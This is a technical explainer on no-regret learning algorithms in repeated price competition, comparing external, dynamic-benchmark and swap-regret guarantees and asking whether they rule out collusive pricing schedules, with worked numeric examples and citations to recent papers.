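Suppose a seller runs the construction on the 101-round schedule and the rival runs a copy of it. Both earn 5 in each of the first 100 rounds, for a total of 500 each. A fixed price of 8.05 would have earned 705, so each has a total regret of about 205. Each then earns another 500 in round 101, for a total of 1,000, while the best fixed price would have earned about 992. Regret stays negative from then on.

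Suppose the rival follows the schedule through round 499 and undercuts in round 500. That is the 96th round of the fifth cycle, so the schedule calls for a price of 10. The rival charges 8.05 and earns 7.05. The seller earns 1.25 instead of 5, and from round 501 it uses the fallback. By then it has earned 4,476. Its benchmark, the best fixed price so far, is 993.1 and would have earned 3,968, so the seller enters the fallback about 508 ahead.

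The table shows how the long-run outcome depends on the rival, assuming the fallback settles on its best fixed price and that price is among those available.

| What the rival does from round 501 | Fallback's price | Seller's profit per round | Rival's profit per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes back to the schedule | 993.1 | 9.82 | 9.91 |
| Charges 8.05 in every round | 6.37 | 5.37 | 1.26 |
| Also runs multiplicative weights | about 2 | about 1 | about 1 |

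The last row assumes that the seller's fallback is also multiplicative weights. Nisan and Zerah prove that two such sellers end up close to the competitive price.

The guarantees can take a very long time to become useful in this market, because the bounds on regret are proportional to the largest possible payoff, here nearly 1,000. With 15 prices, the Exp3 bound is still about 17 per round after a million rounds. It takes about 280 million rounds to fall to 1, which is as much as a seller earns per round at the competitive price. With full feedback, the bound for exponential weights falls to 1 after about 11 million rounds. These are worst-case figures, and the algorithms may do much better in practice. Still, the very expensive round that keeps the schedule free of regret also makes the guarantee weak for a long time after the schedule breaks down.

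### Is the fallback a punishment?

The fallback is meant to protect its user, and any effect on the rival is incidental. In the usual theory of repeated games, by contrast, a trigger strategy deters deviation by making it unprofitable. The papers still use the language of deterrence: Crippa and colleagues call their strategies "trigger-type", and Monnot and Piliouras write that players "punish" deviations.

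Sometimes it hurts the rival badly. If both sellers end up at the competitive price, the rival's profit falls from 9.90 per round to about 1, so one round of competition costs it far more than the 2.05 it gained by undercutting. If the rival undercut in the expensive round instead, it would gain about 492, and it would take about 55 rounds of competition to wipe out that gain.

But a rival who undercuts once and then returns to the schedule isn't punished. The fallback eventually learns to charge 993.1 in every round. The rival then gets all the buyers in the ordinary rounds, and the seller gets nearly all of them in the expensive one. The rival ends up earning 9.91 per round, slightly more than when both followed the schedule.

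A seller determined to punish its rival could charge 0 forever. The rival could then earn at most 0.28 per round, by charging about 1.28. But the seller would earn nothing, while a fixed price of about 1.67 would have earned it 0.67 per round against that rival. Its average regret per round would never shrink, so charging 0 forever would violate the no-regret guarantee.

A temporary deterrent is compatible with the guarantee. Setting a price of 0 for a thousand rounds before switching to the fallback would add only a fixed amount to total regret, which becomes negligible over a long game. The designer can therefore add a deterrent, but the guarantee doesn't require one, because the safety proof doesn't assume that the opponent wants to avoid the fallback.

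### Has the designer simply put the coordination in by hand?

In this construction, someone chose the target, wrote the list, and gave every player a matching copy and the same starting round, so all the coordination took place before the game began. The arrangement is also fragile. If one seller miscounts by one round in the first cycle, then in round 101 one charges 1,000 and sells practically nothing while the other charges 10 and earns twice the expected amount. Both tests then fail, which ends the arrangement.

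The construction therefore gives no reason to expect two separately written programs to coordinate. Even with prices of 10 and 1,000, many ratios of ordinary to expensive rounds would work, and the two designers would have to pick the same one.

Ordinary algorithms may not follow such a schedule. In the simulations by Nisan and Zerah, multiplicative weights and Follow the Perturbed Leader both went to the competitive price. Follow the Perturbed Leader is a no-regret algorithm that adds random noise to each action's past total and plays the action with the highest result. The paper nevertheless describes its theorem as showing that "standard no-external-regret algorithms can sustain arbitrarily high collusive prices". This is too strong, because the theorem relies on the converse result, which provides purpose-built algorithms rather than standard ones.

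The theorem shows that knowing each program has no regret against any opponent is not enough to conclude that the programs will compete. Suppose a regulator required a proof of no external regret for every pricing program and examined each program separately. Two copies of the construction would both pass, and would then charge 10 and 1,000.

The need for a shared design is also less of an obstacle when the sellers get their software from the same provider. Crippa and colleagues note that a platform may run algorithms with strong guarantees on behalf of its users. A single designer could then write every seller's list, and the sellers wouldn't have to agree on anything among themselves.

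A designer can also let the algorithm find the target itself. *Learning to Collude in a Pricing Duopoly* (Meylahn and den Boer, 2022) presents a pricing algorithm for two sellers who don't know how demand depends on price. It makes small price changes and uses the results to decide whether to raise or lower its price. When both sellers use it independently, their prices converge to the levels that maximise joint revenue if both gain from this, and to a competitive equilibrium if not. Against a seller using any of a certain class of other strategies, the algorithm's price converges to the best response to that seller's eventual price.

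The coordination is deliberate here too. Meylahn and den Boer say their work shows how algorithms can be "explicitly designed to learn to collude", and they find that it helps if firms share information about demand and use the same algorithm. When the two firms differ, designers can also choose what the collusion aims for. *Data‐driven collusion and competition in a pricing duopoly with multinomial logit demand* (Loots and den Boer, 2023) shows that maximising joint revenue can leave one firm worse off than competition would, and it constructs other forms of collusion that always benefit both.

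Meylahn and den Boer's algorithm needs less preparation than a fixed schedule, but it protects its user against a narrower range of opponents. It also generally can't be a no-regret algorithm, because when it colludes with its copy, both prices settle at a level where either seller could usually earn more by charging a different price. If undercutting a steady high price would be profitable, a designer who wants both high prices and the no-regret guarantee has to make the prices vary, as the schedule of 10 and 1,000 does.

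## Does a guarantee suited to changing conditions rule the coordination out?

The schedule of 10 and 1,000 leaves no regret because a single fixed price can undercut only one of the two. A seller who charged 8.05 in the hundred ordinary rounds and 993.1 in the expensive one would earn about 1,697 per cycle instead of 1,000. A stricter benchmark, which required algorithms to do as well as the best sequence of prices and not just the best single price, might therefore make high prices of this kind impossible.

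Sellers have their own reasons to want a stronger benchmark than the best fixed price. Competitors come and go and demand shifts, so even that price can be a poor one for much of the year.

### Comparing the player with a sequence of actions

Crippa and colleagues give an example with two sellers who have no costs and can each charge 2 or 4. Each seller's sales equal 4 minus its own price plus three quarters of its rival's price. The table lists seller 1's profit first.

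| | Seller 2 charges 2 | Seller 2 charges 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller 1 charges 2 | 7, 7 | 10, 6 |
| Seller 1 charges 4 | 6, 10 | 12, 12 |

The best reply is always to match the other seller's price. Suppose seller 2 charges 4 for the first third of the game and 2 after that. Seller 1 would average (12 + 6 + 6)/3 = 8 by always charging 4, and (10 + 7 + 7)/3 = 8 by always charging 2. It would average (12 + 7 + 7)/3 = 8.67 by switching from 4 to 2 when seller 2 does. The difference of 2/3 per round doesn't shrink as the game gets longer, yet a seller who averaged 8 would have no external regret.

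A dynamic benchmark is the best sequence of actions in hindsight that changes action at most a stated number of times, C. Write xₜ for the sequence's action in round t, aₜ for the player's own action and a₋ₜ for what the others did. Regret per round over T rounds is then

(1/T) × [ max over sequences with at most C changes of Σₜ u(xₜ, a₋ₜ) − Σₜ u(aₜ, a₋ₜ) ].

With C = 0 this is external regret, and with C = T − 1 the comparison is with a best reply in every round. The limit applies only to the comparison sequence, so the player and its opponents can change their actions any number of times.

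The limit may also grow with the length of the game, T, and is then written C_T. An algorithm is dynamic benchmark consistent if this regret per round goes to zero or below against every possible opponent as T grows. It is then also a no-regret algorithm, since a fixed action is a sequence with no changes. So when all players use such algorithms, their joint distribution of play must still approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. It isn't obvious whether the distribution has to end up in some smaller part of that set.

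### The set of possible outcomes stays the same

The stronger guarantee doesn't rule the coordination out. Crippa and colleagues prove that for any limit C_T that becomes negligible relative to T, such as √T, the reachable joint distributions are still the whole set of coarse correlated equilibria. More exactly, this is the smallest closed set (one that includes its own boundary) that play is certain to approach when every player has the guarantee. Someone who knew only that every player had it could not exclude any coarse correlated equilibrium. The result holds even if the players have different limits.

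The proof uses the same schedule and test as before, but replaces the fallback with one that meets the stronger guarantee. It also has to show that players who stay on schedule have no regret against a changing sequence. In one version of the argument, the schedule repeats every K rounds and payoffs lie between 0 and h.

1. Take any sequence with at most C changes, and divide the game into cycles of K rounds.
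2. In a complete cycle with no change inside it, the sequence plays one fixed action, which by the earlier argument cannot beat the schedule. The sequence gains nothing here.
3. In a cycle with a change inside it, the sequence can gain, but never more than Kh. There are at most C such cycles.
4. The unfinished cycle at the end adds less than Kh.

The total gain is therefore at most (C + 1)Kh, which, divided by T, goes to zero whenever C_T/T does. If another player deviates, the earlier argument about separate stretches of the game still applies, and total regret is at most (C + 1)Kh plus the fallback's regret.

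With a cycle of 101 rounds and 10,000 changes in 100 million rounds, the changes affect about 1.01 million rounds, or 1% of the game. Crippa and colleagues count more cautiously, setting aside two cycles for every interval between changes, which gives 2%.

The pricing schedule does better than this bound because a fixed price of 993.1 earns about 7.9 less than the schedule per cycle, or about 7.8 million less over the game's 990,000 cycles. Starting from that fixed price, a seller who drops to 8.05 for the ordinary rounds of one cycle and then goes back up uses two changes and gains about 705. With 10,000 changes, the seller could do this in 5,000 cycles and gain about 3.5 million, which is less than the 7.8 million shortfall. Overtaking the schedule would take roughly 22,000 changes.

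The order of play now matters, unlike with external regret. If the sellers charged 10 for the first 99% of the game and 1,000 for the rest, the joint distribution would be practically the same, but a seller could gain about 6.9 per round by switching once, from a price of 8.05 to 993.1. The stronger guarantee rules out this slow version, but it does not change the set of possible distributions, because the players can produce the same distribution by alternating quickly.

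### Benchmarks that change in every cycle

A benchmark with two changes for every 101 rounds would undercut both prices in every cycle, and the schedule would leave a regret of about 6.9 per round. Even changes in 0.03% of the rounds would be enough to produce some regret. But the limit would then have to grow in proportion to the length of the game, and Crippa and colleagues prove that this is usually too much to ask:

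- If C_T/T goes to zero, algorithms with the guarantee exist for every game.
- If C_T/T does not go to zero, they exist only when the player has one action that is a best reply to everything the others might do.

The obstacle is an opponent who acts at random. In the market with prices of 2 and 4, suppose the rival chooses its price by a fair coin toss each round. Always charging 4 earns 9 on average, and always charging 2 earns 8.5. No algorithm can average more than 9, because none can predict the coin. The best sequence in hindsight matches the rival's price in every round and averages 9.5, so the player's expected regret is at least 0.5 per round, however long the game lasts.

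The rival needs to toss the coin only occasionally. If the benchmark may change in 1% of rounds, the rival can charge 4 in 199 of every 200 rounds and toss a coin in the other. The benchmark then needs at most two changes per 200 rounds to match the rival, and expected regret is at least 0.0025 per round, however long the game lasts.

In the published proof, the opponents randomise between two combinations of actions that have no best reply in common. This leaves a small gap, because when an opponent has three actions, each pair may share a best reply even though all three do not. Suppose the player and the opponent each choose a number from 1 to 3, and the player scores 1 if the numbers differ and 0 if they match. The theorem still holds in this game, because an opponent who draws the three numbers with equal probability keeps the player's average at 2/3, while the best sequence of choices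 scores 1 every time.

The exception for games with a single best reply doesn't help much with coordination. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can match even the most flexible benchmark by always defecting, but ordinary no-regret algorithms already end up defecting.

A seller can also strengthen the benchmark by including repeating patterns. If it suspected a 101-round cycle, it could run 101 separate no-regret algorithms, one for each position in the cycle, and do as well as the best pattern that repeats every 101 rounds, including the pattern that undercuts both prices. That guarantee is achievable, and it would expose this schedule. But the sellers could switch to a cycle of 102 rounds, with 101 ordinary rounds and one expensive one. The expensive round would fall in a different position of the 101-round cycle each time, so each of the 101 algorithms would face the same overall mixture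 of prices as before.

These results concern what the guarantee permits. Crippa and colleagues leave open what particular algorithms with the guarantee do when they play each other, and whether the stronger guarantee raises the payoff that a player can count on against hostile opponents who must themselves use no-regret algorithms.

### How much the stronger guarantee costs

The simplest way to get the guarantee is to run an ordinary no-regret algorithm for a block of Δ rounds, throw away its records and start again. A sequence with C changes plays a fixed action in all but at most C of the blocks, and in those the ordinary guarantee applies. For exponential weights with full feedback and k actions, regret per round is then at most

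2h × √(ln k / Δ) + CΔh/T.

Short blocks make the first term large because the algorithm has little time to learn, while long blocks make the second term large because each change can spoil a whole block. With 15 actions, payoffs up to 1, a million rounds and ten changes, the best block length is about 3,000 rounds. The bound is then 0.09 per round, about 27 times the bound for a fixed action.

The other common method keeps the records but prevents the algorithm from putting too much weight on a few actions. Exp3S, a variant of Exp3 for bandit feedback, adds a small, equal share of the total weight to every action after each round, so an action that has done badly for a long time can still recover quickly if conditions change. *Equilibria under Dynamic Benchmark Consistency in Non-Stationary Multi-Agent Systems* quotes a bound for Exp3S from earlier work, which comes to about 0.14 per round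 with the same numbers as above.

The guarantee is therefore even less of an obstacle to coordination in games of realistic length. With 10,000 changes in 100 million rounds, a player on a 101-round schedule can lose at most about 0.01h per round, well below the bound of about 0.19h for the best restarting scheme, which was designed to meet the guarantee.

### When the game itself changes

So far only the players' actions have changed, but in the 2025 paper the payoffs can change too, and then the stronger guarantee makes a practical difference. In the paper's main example, two sellers with logit demand and no costs each charge 1 or 2. Halfway through the season, customers become more sensitive to price. The demand formula gives the following profit per customer for a seller:

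| | Rival charges 2 | Rival charges 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First half, charging 2 | 0.96 | 0.63 |
| First half, charging 1 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Second half, charging 2 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| Second half, charging 1 | 0.78 | 0.47 |

Charging 2 is the dominant action in the first half and charging 1 is dominant in the second, so each half has only one coarse correlated equilibrium. Crippa and colleagues simulated two sellers using Exp3 and averaged the results of 750 runs. Play converged to both sellers charging 2 in the first half, but it did not converge to both charging 1 in the second.

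They also tried one Exp3 seller against a rival who always charged the dominant price, and the Exp3 seller still adapted too slowly. Always charging 2 against that rival earns 0.62 on average over the season, while always charging 1 earns 0.57. A seller who never lowers its price therefore has no external regret, so adapting slowly doesn't violate Exp3's guarantee. Lowering the price from 2 to 1 halfway would have earned 0.72. When both sellers used Exp3S, tuned for a benchmark with one change, play converged to the right equilibrium in each half.

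The second half of the season is a prisoner's dilemma. If both sellers stay at 2, each earns 0.77, compared with 0.47 at the competitive price, but either could gain about 0.01 by lowering its price while the rival stays at 2. Because this gain is so small and Exp3 is slow to unlearn what worked before, two Exp3 sellers can keep prices too high for a while without any schedule or shared pattern. The stronger guarantee does remove high prices caused by this slow adjustment.

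To measure how well play follows a changing game, the paper introduces tracking error. Divide the game into stretches within which the payoffs stay the same. For each stretch, measure the distance between the joint distribution of play in that stretch and the nearest coarse correlated equilibrium of its game. Then

tracking error = Σ (length of stretch) × (distance in that stretch).

If tracking error per round goes to zero, play follows the changing equilibria on average, though it may miss them completely for some short stretches. If both sellers in the example stayed at 2 all season, their distance from equilibrium would be zero in the first half and √2 in the second, so tracking error would be about 0.71 per round.

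The strongest results are for games like this one, in which each player always has one action that is best whatever the others do. If the payoffs change at most C_T times over T rounds, and C_T/T goes to zero, then the tracking error per round goes to zero for every combination of dynamic benchmark consistent algorithms. Conversely, if one player's algorithm lacks the guarantee for the number of changes in that player's payoffs, there is a sequence of such games in which the tracking error per round does not go to zero, even though all the other players make a best reply in every round.

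### Good stretches can hide bad ones

In general games the guarantee isn't quite enough, because a player can make up for bad play in one stretch with good play in another. In an example in the paper's appendix, the game changes once, halfway through. In the first half, the player gets 1 for matching the opponent and −1 otherwise. The opponent plays L for the first quarter of the rounds and R for the second quarter, and the player matches it with A and then B. In the second half, A pays 1/4 and B pays −1/4 whatever the opponent does, but the player keeps playing B.

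The player averages 1/2 − 1/8 = 3/8. It plays A and then B, which is the best sequence with a single change, so it has no regret even though it spends half the game on a clearly worse action.

A benchmark with two changes would reveal the mistake, but raising the limit on changes does not solve the problem in general. If the opponent alternated between L and R in every round of the first half, a player who matched it would build up a large lead over any sequence with few changes. The player could then waste that lead in the second half.

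The paper therefore adds a condition for general games. The sum of the player's regret over all stretches, counting any stretch with negative regret as zero, must be negligible compared with T. If every player meets this condition and V_T/T goes to zero, tracking error per round goes to zero too. Exp3S meets it with suitable settings, and so does any restarted no-regret algorithm if its blocks keep getting longer but stay short compared with T/(V_T + 1). The example in the paper's appendix shows that not every dynamic benchmark consistent algorithm meets the condition, although the paper conjectures in its conclusion that they all do.

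Two assumptions limit how widely these results apply. One is that V_T counts every change in payoffs in full, however small. The theorems still apply when demand is random, as long as its underlying distribution seldom changes, but they are of no use if that distribution drifts slightly in every round.

Small regret must also mean that play is close to equilibrium, and whether it does depends on the game. In one of the paper's examples, both players have a dominant action, so the only coarse correlated equilibrium is for both to play their dominant actions. But a player who always plays the other action loses only δ per round, where δ can be arbitrarily small. Regret is then tiny even though play is as far from equilibrium as possible. The main results cover only games that come from a finite list, which limits this problem.

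Other researchers try to track Nash equilibria in changing games, usually in more specialised settings. For example, *Online Learning in Stabilized Linear Dynamical Games with Adversarial Disturbances* (2025) proves tracking guarantees for players with a common interest and costs that change over time.

Sellers can have low tracking error and still charge very high prices, because the coarse correlated equilibria of each stretch can include such prices. They could follow one schedule until demand changed and then switch to another, though both would need to know the new schedule and when to start it.

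### Replacing one action at a time

The 2025 paper also applies its method to internal regret, which is like swap regret but replaces only one action with another. The dynamic version divides the game into at most C_T + 1 intervals and allows a different replacement in each. If all players have this guarantee and C_T/T goes to zero, the smallest closed set that play must approach is the set of correlated equilibria, in which each action a player takes is a best reply to what the others do when the player takes it. Ordinary internal regret gives the same set, so here too, letting the benchmark change over time rules out no additional outcomes.

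Tracking is easier with internal regret and doesn't require the extra condition for general games. Replacing an action with itself changes nothing, so internal regret is never negative over any stretch of rounds. This means a player can't use negative regret from one stretch to offset positive regret in another.

Crippa and colleagues distinguish between external benchmarks, which depend only on what the other players did, and internal ones, which also depend on the player's own actions. They conjecture that every external benchmark leads to the whole set of coarse correlated equilibria. If they are right, making the comparison more flexible over time will never be enough to rule out high prices like those in the 101-round schedule.

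## Does a guarantee about each separate action rule the coordination out?

Swap regret is measured against a separate replacement for each action, so a guarantee of low swap regret rules out the 101-round schedule. In the standard models of price competition, it also rules out every other way of keeping prices up, if enough sellers have it. The guarantee does not stop players from correlating their actions when each gains immediately by doing so.

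### Swap regret and correlated equilibrium

Let f be a rule that assigns a replacement to each action, which may be the action itself. Swap regret per round is

R_swap = (1/n) × max over f of Σᵢ [uᵢ(f(aᵢ)) − uᵢ(aᵢ)].

The best f replaces each action with the single action that would have done best in the rounds where the player chose the original. If f must replace every action with the same one, the formula gives external regret, so swap regret is always at least as large as external regret. Swap regret is also never negative, because f can leave every action unchanged.

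In the earlier four-round example, A was worth 1 in each of the first two rounds, B was worth 1 in each of the last two, and the player chose B, A, A, A. Replacing B with A in round 1 gains 1. Replacing A with B in the other three rounds also gains 1, because the player earned 1 in those rounds and would have earned 2 with B. Swap regret is therefore 2/4 = 0.5 per round, twice the external regret.

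The corresponding equilibrium is stricter too. A joint distribution q is a correlated equilibrium if, for every player i, every action a and every alternative b,

Σ q(a, a₋ᵢ) × [uᵢ(b, a₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(a, a₋ᵢ)] ≤ 0,

where the sum runs over everything the other players might do. In terms of the mediator, a player now hears the recommendation first and only then decides whether to follow it. With two sellers and 15 prices there are 420 inequalities of this kind, compared with 30 for coarse correlated equilibrium.

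Hartline credits Foster and Vohra (1997) and Hart and Mas-Colell (2000) with showing that simple learning procedures lead to the set of correlated equilibria. The proof works like the one for external regret. When q is the record of play, the left side of the inequality is the average gain per round that player i would have made by playing b whenever it played a. This gain is at most the player's swap regret, so if everyone's swap regret goes to zero, the joint distribution approaches this set.

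### Turning a no-regret algorithm into a no-swap-regret one

In 2007, Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour published a general method for converting any no-regret algorithm into one with low swap regret. The method works as follows for a player with k actions.

1. Run k copies of the no-regret algorithm, one for each action. Copy A's job is to find the best substitute for A.
2. In each round, collect the probabilities that each copy recommends.
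3. Find a set of probabilities p with the following property: picking a copy at random according to p, and then drawing an action from that copy's recommendation, produces each action with exactly its probability under p.
4. Draw the action from p.
5. After the round, report all the payoffs to every copy, but multiply the payoffs reported to each copy by the probability that p gave to its action.

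Suppose there are two actions, A and B. Copy A recommends action A with probability 0.9, and copy B recommends it with probability 0.3. Step 3 requires p(A) = 0.9 × p(A) + 0.3 × p(B), so p(A) is 3/4 and p(B) is 1/4. If the payoffs in this round are 0.4 for action A and 1 for action B, copy A receives 0.3 for action A and 0.75 for action B, and copy B receives 0.1 and 0.25. Suitable probabilities always exist because they are the stationary distribution of a Markov chain, a process that jumps between actions with fixed probabilities.

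The proof adds up the copies' guarantees. On the payoffs it received, copy A does almost as well as the best fixed substitute for A, and copy B does the same for B. Step 3 ensures that the copies' recommendations, taken together, are exactly what the algorithm plays, so the sum compares the algorithm's own payoff with what it would have earned by replacing every action with its best substitute. If each of the k copies has regret of at most r, the algorithm's swap regret is at most kr.

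With exponential weights as the base algorithm, this gives a bound of 2kh × √(ln k / n). Hartline notes that choosing the base algorithm more carefully lowers it to 2h × √(k ln k / n). For 15 actions, payoffs up to 1 and a million rounds, the lower bound is about 0.013 per round, roughly four times the bound for external regret. The method also works with bandit feedback if the player estimates the missing payoffs as Exp3 does.

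### Why the highest price cannot survive

On the 101-round schedule, replacing the price of 10 with 8.05 gains about 205 per cycle, and replacing 1,000 with 993.1 gains about 492. Swap regret is therefore about 6.9 per round, compared with a payoff of 9.9. Changing how often the sellers charge each price wouldn't eliminate this regret, because replacing one price doesn't reduce the payoff in rounds where they charge the other.

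More elaborate patterns fail as well, because the highest price in use is never a best reply. Suppose neither seller ever charges more than 10. The best reply to a rival at 10 is 8.05, and the best reply to any lower price is lower still. A seller's profit falls steadily as its price rises above the best reply, so 8.05 earns more than 10 whatever the rival charges. A seller with no swap regret therefore can't be charging 10. The same reasoning applies to each new highest price, so the ceiling drops from 10 to 8.05, then to 6.37, 4.99, 3.92 and on towards 2, the competitive price. A similar argument rules out prices that are too low, raising the floor from 0 to 1.28, then to 1.67 and 1.84.

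The argument needs a highest price to start from. Nisan and Zerah assume a finite list of prices that extends to both sides of the competitive price, with gaps of at most ε. For logit demand, they prove that only prices within 2ε of the competitive price remain, whether or not buyers can choose to buy nothing. The result covers sellers with no swap regret and, more broadly, algorithms that learn to avoid actions that almost always did worse than some alternative. In the usual experimental market, the 15 prices are about 0.04 apart, so both sellers must end up within about 0.08 of the competitive price of 1.47, far below the monopoly price of 1.925.

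When the cheapest seller gets all the buyers, undercutting is even more attractive. Suppose both sellers have a cost of 0.50, prices move in cents, and the highest price either ever charges is 0.80. A seller at 0.80 makes a sale only if its rival is also at 0.80, and then earns 0.30 per buyer from half the buyers. At 0.79 it would have earned 0.29 per buyer from all of them. The incentive to undercut ends two cents above cost, because 0.02 from half the buyers is no worse than 0.01 from all of them. Maiti and colleagues prove that undercutting limits profits in this way for two sellers with equal costs, any demand that does not increase with price, evenly spaced prices and an equal split of the buyers when prices tie. Each seller earns at most one price step times the demand at one step above cost. The best coarse correlated equilibria, by comparison, give roughly 37% of the monopoly profit.

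The stronger guarantee isn't always needed to rule out coordination. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) computed coarse correlated equilibria for a market with linear demand and found only prices near the Nash equilibrium, so low external regret was enough in that market.

Low swap regret does not always determine a single price either. Maiti and colleagues prove that when two sellers' costs differ, the higher-cost seller earns nothing in any correlated equilibrium, but the other's profit can vary. They simulated a seller with no costs against a rival with a cost of 0.5 or 1, when every buyer would pay up to 1. Both sellers used Blum and Mansour's method with exponential weights for ten million rounds. With a rival cost of 0.5, the most frequent price was close to 0.5, as expected if the lower-cost seller just undercut its rival. With a rival cost of 1,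 the most frequent price was only about 0.8. That price rose when the higher-cost seller learned faster and fell when the lower-cost seller did.

### When only one seller has the guarantee

The argument about the highest price relies on both sellers abandoning it. Maiti and colleagues show that high prices can persist if one of two sellers has low swap regret but the other has only low external regret. In their construction, seller 1 varies its price from round to round. Seller 2 charges one step more than seller 1 half the time, and otherwise sets its margin over cost at half of seller 1's.

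Seller 1 wins the market half the time at its full margin. To win every time, it would have to halve its margin, which would gain it nothing, so each of its prices is a best reply. Seller 2 could gain by slightly undercutting seller 1 in every round, but it would need a different price each time, and external regret compares its profit only with what a fixed price would have earned. If costs are zero, every buyer will pay up to 1 and the price steps are very small, a suitable distribution of seller 1's prices gives it about 10% of the monopoly profit and seller 2 about 5%. With three or more sellers, Maiti and colleagues prove that two with low swap regret are enough to bring the market price down, whatever the others do.

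When a seller has private information, prices can also be high without creating external regret. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) gives an example with two sellers, whose costs are 0.1 and 0.2. Each buyer's values for the two products are drawn independently at random between 0 and 1. The competitive prices are about 0.50 and 0.55. Seller 1 can recognise buyers who value both products at 0.5 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, while seller 2 always charges 0.66.

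Seller 1 then earns about 0.178 per buyer. The best fixed price, about 0.52, would have earned 0.177, so seller 1 has no external regret. Its profit from knowing who the low-value buyers are makes up for what it loses by not competing for the rest. Swap regret measures that loss separately, because seller 1 charges the two groups different prices. If seller 1 had kept the discount for low-value buyers and charged everyone else 0.60, it would have earned about 0.013 more.

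This example only partly shows that external regret is an inadequate test, because seller 2 does have some external regret. It would have earned about 0.008 more per buyer with a fixed price of about 0.57. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (2025) gives an example without this weakness, a market in which both sellers' external regret vanishes, both charge high prices in a constant share of rounds, and both earn more than they would in a correlated equilibrium. For this reason, both papers base their proposed audits of pricing algorithms on swap regret, which they call calibrated regret.

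### Coordination that each player wants to keep

In the game of chicken, two drivers meet at a narrow junction, and each can give way or drive on. The table lists the first driver's payoff first.

| | Second driver gives way | Second driver drives on |
|---|---|---|
| First driver gives way | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| First driver drives on | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In one Nash equilibrium, each driver gives way with probability 2/3. Each then averages 4.67, and they crash in one round out of nine.

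The drivers can do better with a cycle of four rounds. Both give way in the first two rounds, only the first driver drives on in the third, and only the second drives on in the fourth. Nobody crashes, and each driver averages (6 + 6 + 7 + 2)/4 = 5.25. Each driver earns 6 + 6 + 2 = 14 in the three rounds when it gives way, and would have earned 7 + 7 + 0 = 14 by driving on in all three. In the round when it drives on, it earns 7 and would have earned 6 by giving way. Swap regret is therefore zero, so this cycle is a correlated equilibrium, and no correlated equilibrium gives the two drivers a higher total.

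If both always gave way, each would get 6, but each could have gained 1 per round by driving on. Low swap regret rules out always giving way for the same reason it rules out matching high prices. Players can keep an arrangement only if each action is in their own interest when they take it, with the others' actions held fixed, which is true of a traffic light but not of a price-fixing agreement.

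In chicken, the stronger guarantee rules out nothing that the weaker one allows. Each player has only two actions, so one who replaces every "give way" with "drive on" drives on in every round. External regret therefore already covers each possible replacement. The two guarantees can differ only when a player has at least three actions.

Players can also reach this kind of correlation without a schedule. Hartline describes a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win pays 1, a loss costs 1 and a tie costs both players 6. If the players take turns switching to the best reply to each other's last action, they cycle through the six combinations that aren't ties and average zero. In the only Nash equilibrium, they choose at random, tie a third of the time and average −2. The players in the cycle keep changing their actions, but the joint distribution of those actions is a correlated equilibrium.

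Correlation of this kind can be valuable to the players. If the two drivers alternate who goes first, each averages 4.5 per round, while the best fixed action would have earned only 4, so the timing of their actions is worth 0.5 per round to each. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, ask whether learners could avoid creating this value by reaching a correlated equilibrium where some fixed action would have done just as well for each player. Every game has such equilibria, including all its Nash equilibria, but the researchers prove that learning can't be relied on to find them. When any no-swap-regret algorithm plays an opponent from a broad class of algorithms that respond gradually to small differences in payoff, then for any sufficiently large number of rounds, there is a game in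 which their joint distribution of play stays a fixed distance away from all such equilibria.

The paper argues that a ban on every implicit exchange of useful information between pricing algorithms would therefore also exclude algorithms that compete properly. This seems right, but the theorem relies on specially constructed games and doesn't show that the problem arises in a typical market. In markets where the highest-price argument applies, sellers with low swap regret end up so close to the competitive price that they have little room to correlate their prices.

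### How long it takes with many actions

Low swap regret costs time, and the cost rises with the number of actions. To bring the average down to 0.01 with payoffs up to 1, the bounds above require the following numbers of rounds:

| Number of actions | External regret | Swap regret |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 108,000 | 1.6 million |
| 1,000 | 276,000 | 276 million |

For a seller who can choose any price from 0.01 to 10.00, the guarantee may have little practical use. In 2023, Dagan, Daskalakis, Fishelson and Golowich, and separately Peng and Rubinstein, found methods whose running time depends much less on the number of actions. For a fixed target ε, the number of rounds needed grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of actions. But that power grows roughly like 1/ε, so these methods help most when there are very many actions and a rough guarantee is enough.

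Players who all use the same algorithm can do much better than these worst-case figures, because their opponents are then predictable. *Near-Optimal No-Regret Learning for Correlated Equilibria in Multi-Player General-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2021) studies optimistic multiplicative weights, which treats the latest payoffs as a forecast of the next ones. The paper builds this algorithm into two methods for achieving low swap regret, one of them Blum and Mansour's. With both, average swap regret over T rounds falls almost as fast as 1/T. The best earlier result was T^(−3/4), and the worst-case bounds fall only as 1/√T.

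The new bounds still depend on the number of actions, k. For Blum and Mansour's method, the bound grows faster than k⁴. The other method controls internal regret, which considers replacing only one action at a time, and its bound grows only with ln k. Swap regret can be up to k times internal regret, so this method's bound on swap regret grows with k ln k. The learning rates behind these fast results may not protect a player against a hostile opponent, but Anagnostides and colleagues show that an algorithm can achieve both the fast results and this protection if it adapts its learning rate as it goes.

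Swap regret must be very close to zero to rule out high prices. Suppose two sellers have no costs, the cheaper one gets all the buyers, and every buyer pays up to 1. Each seller independently draws a price that is at least x with probability 0.1/x, for every x between 0.1 and 1. Any price in this range below 1 earns 0.1 on average, because the chance of being cheaper falls in proportion as the price rises. A price of exactly 1 earns only 0.05, because it sells only when the other seller also charges 1 and they split the market. A price just below 1 would have earned 0.1. Each seller charges exactly 1 in a tenth of the rounds, so swap regret is only 0.005 per round, yet each earns 0.095 per round, nearly a tenth of the monopoly profit.

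This is because, in the highest-price argument, removing the top price takes away the reason for charging the next one down, but that reason weakens only once the top price is rare enough. A small amount of regret from charging the top price can therefore support a range of lower prices.

### What gradient-based algorithms guarantee

Many ordinary algorithms, such as projected gradient ascent, have low external regret but not low swap regret. Projected gradient ascent raises the probability of each action in proportion to its latest payoff, then moves to the nearest set of valid probabilities. In simulated auctions, gradient-based methods often find the Nash equilibrium even when coarse correlated equilibria allow very different outcomes, so external regret seems to understate what these methods achieve.

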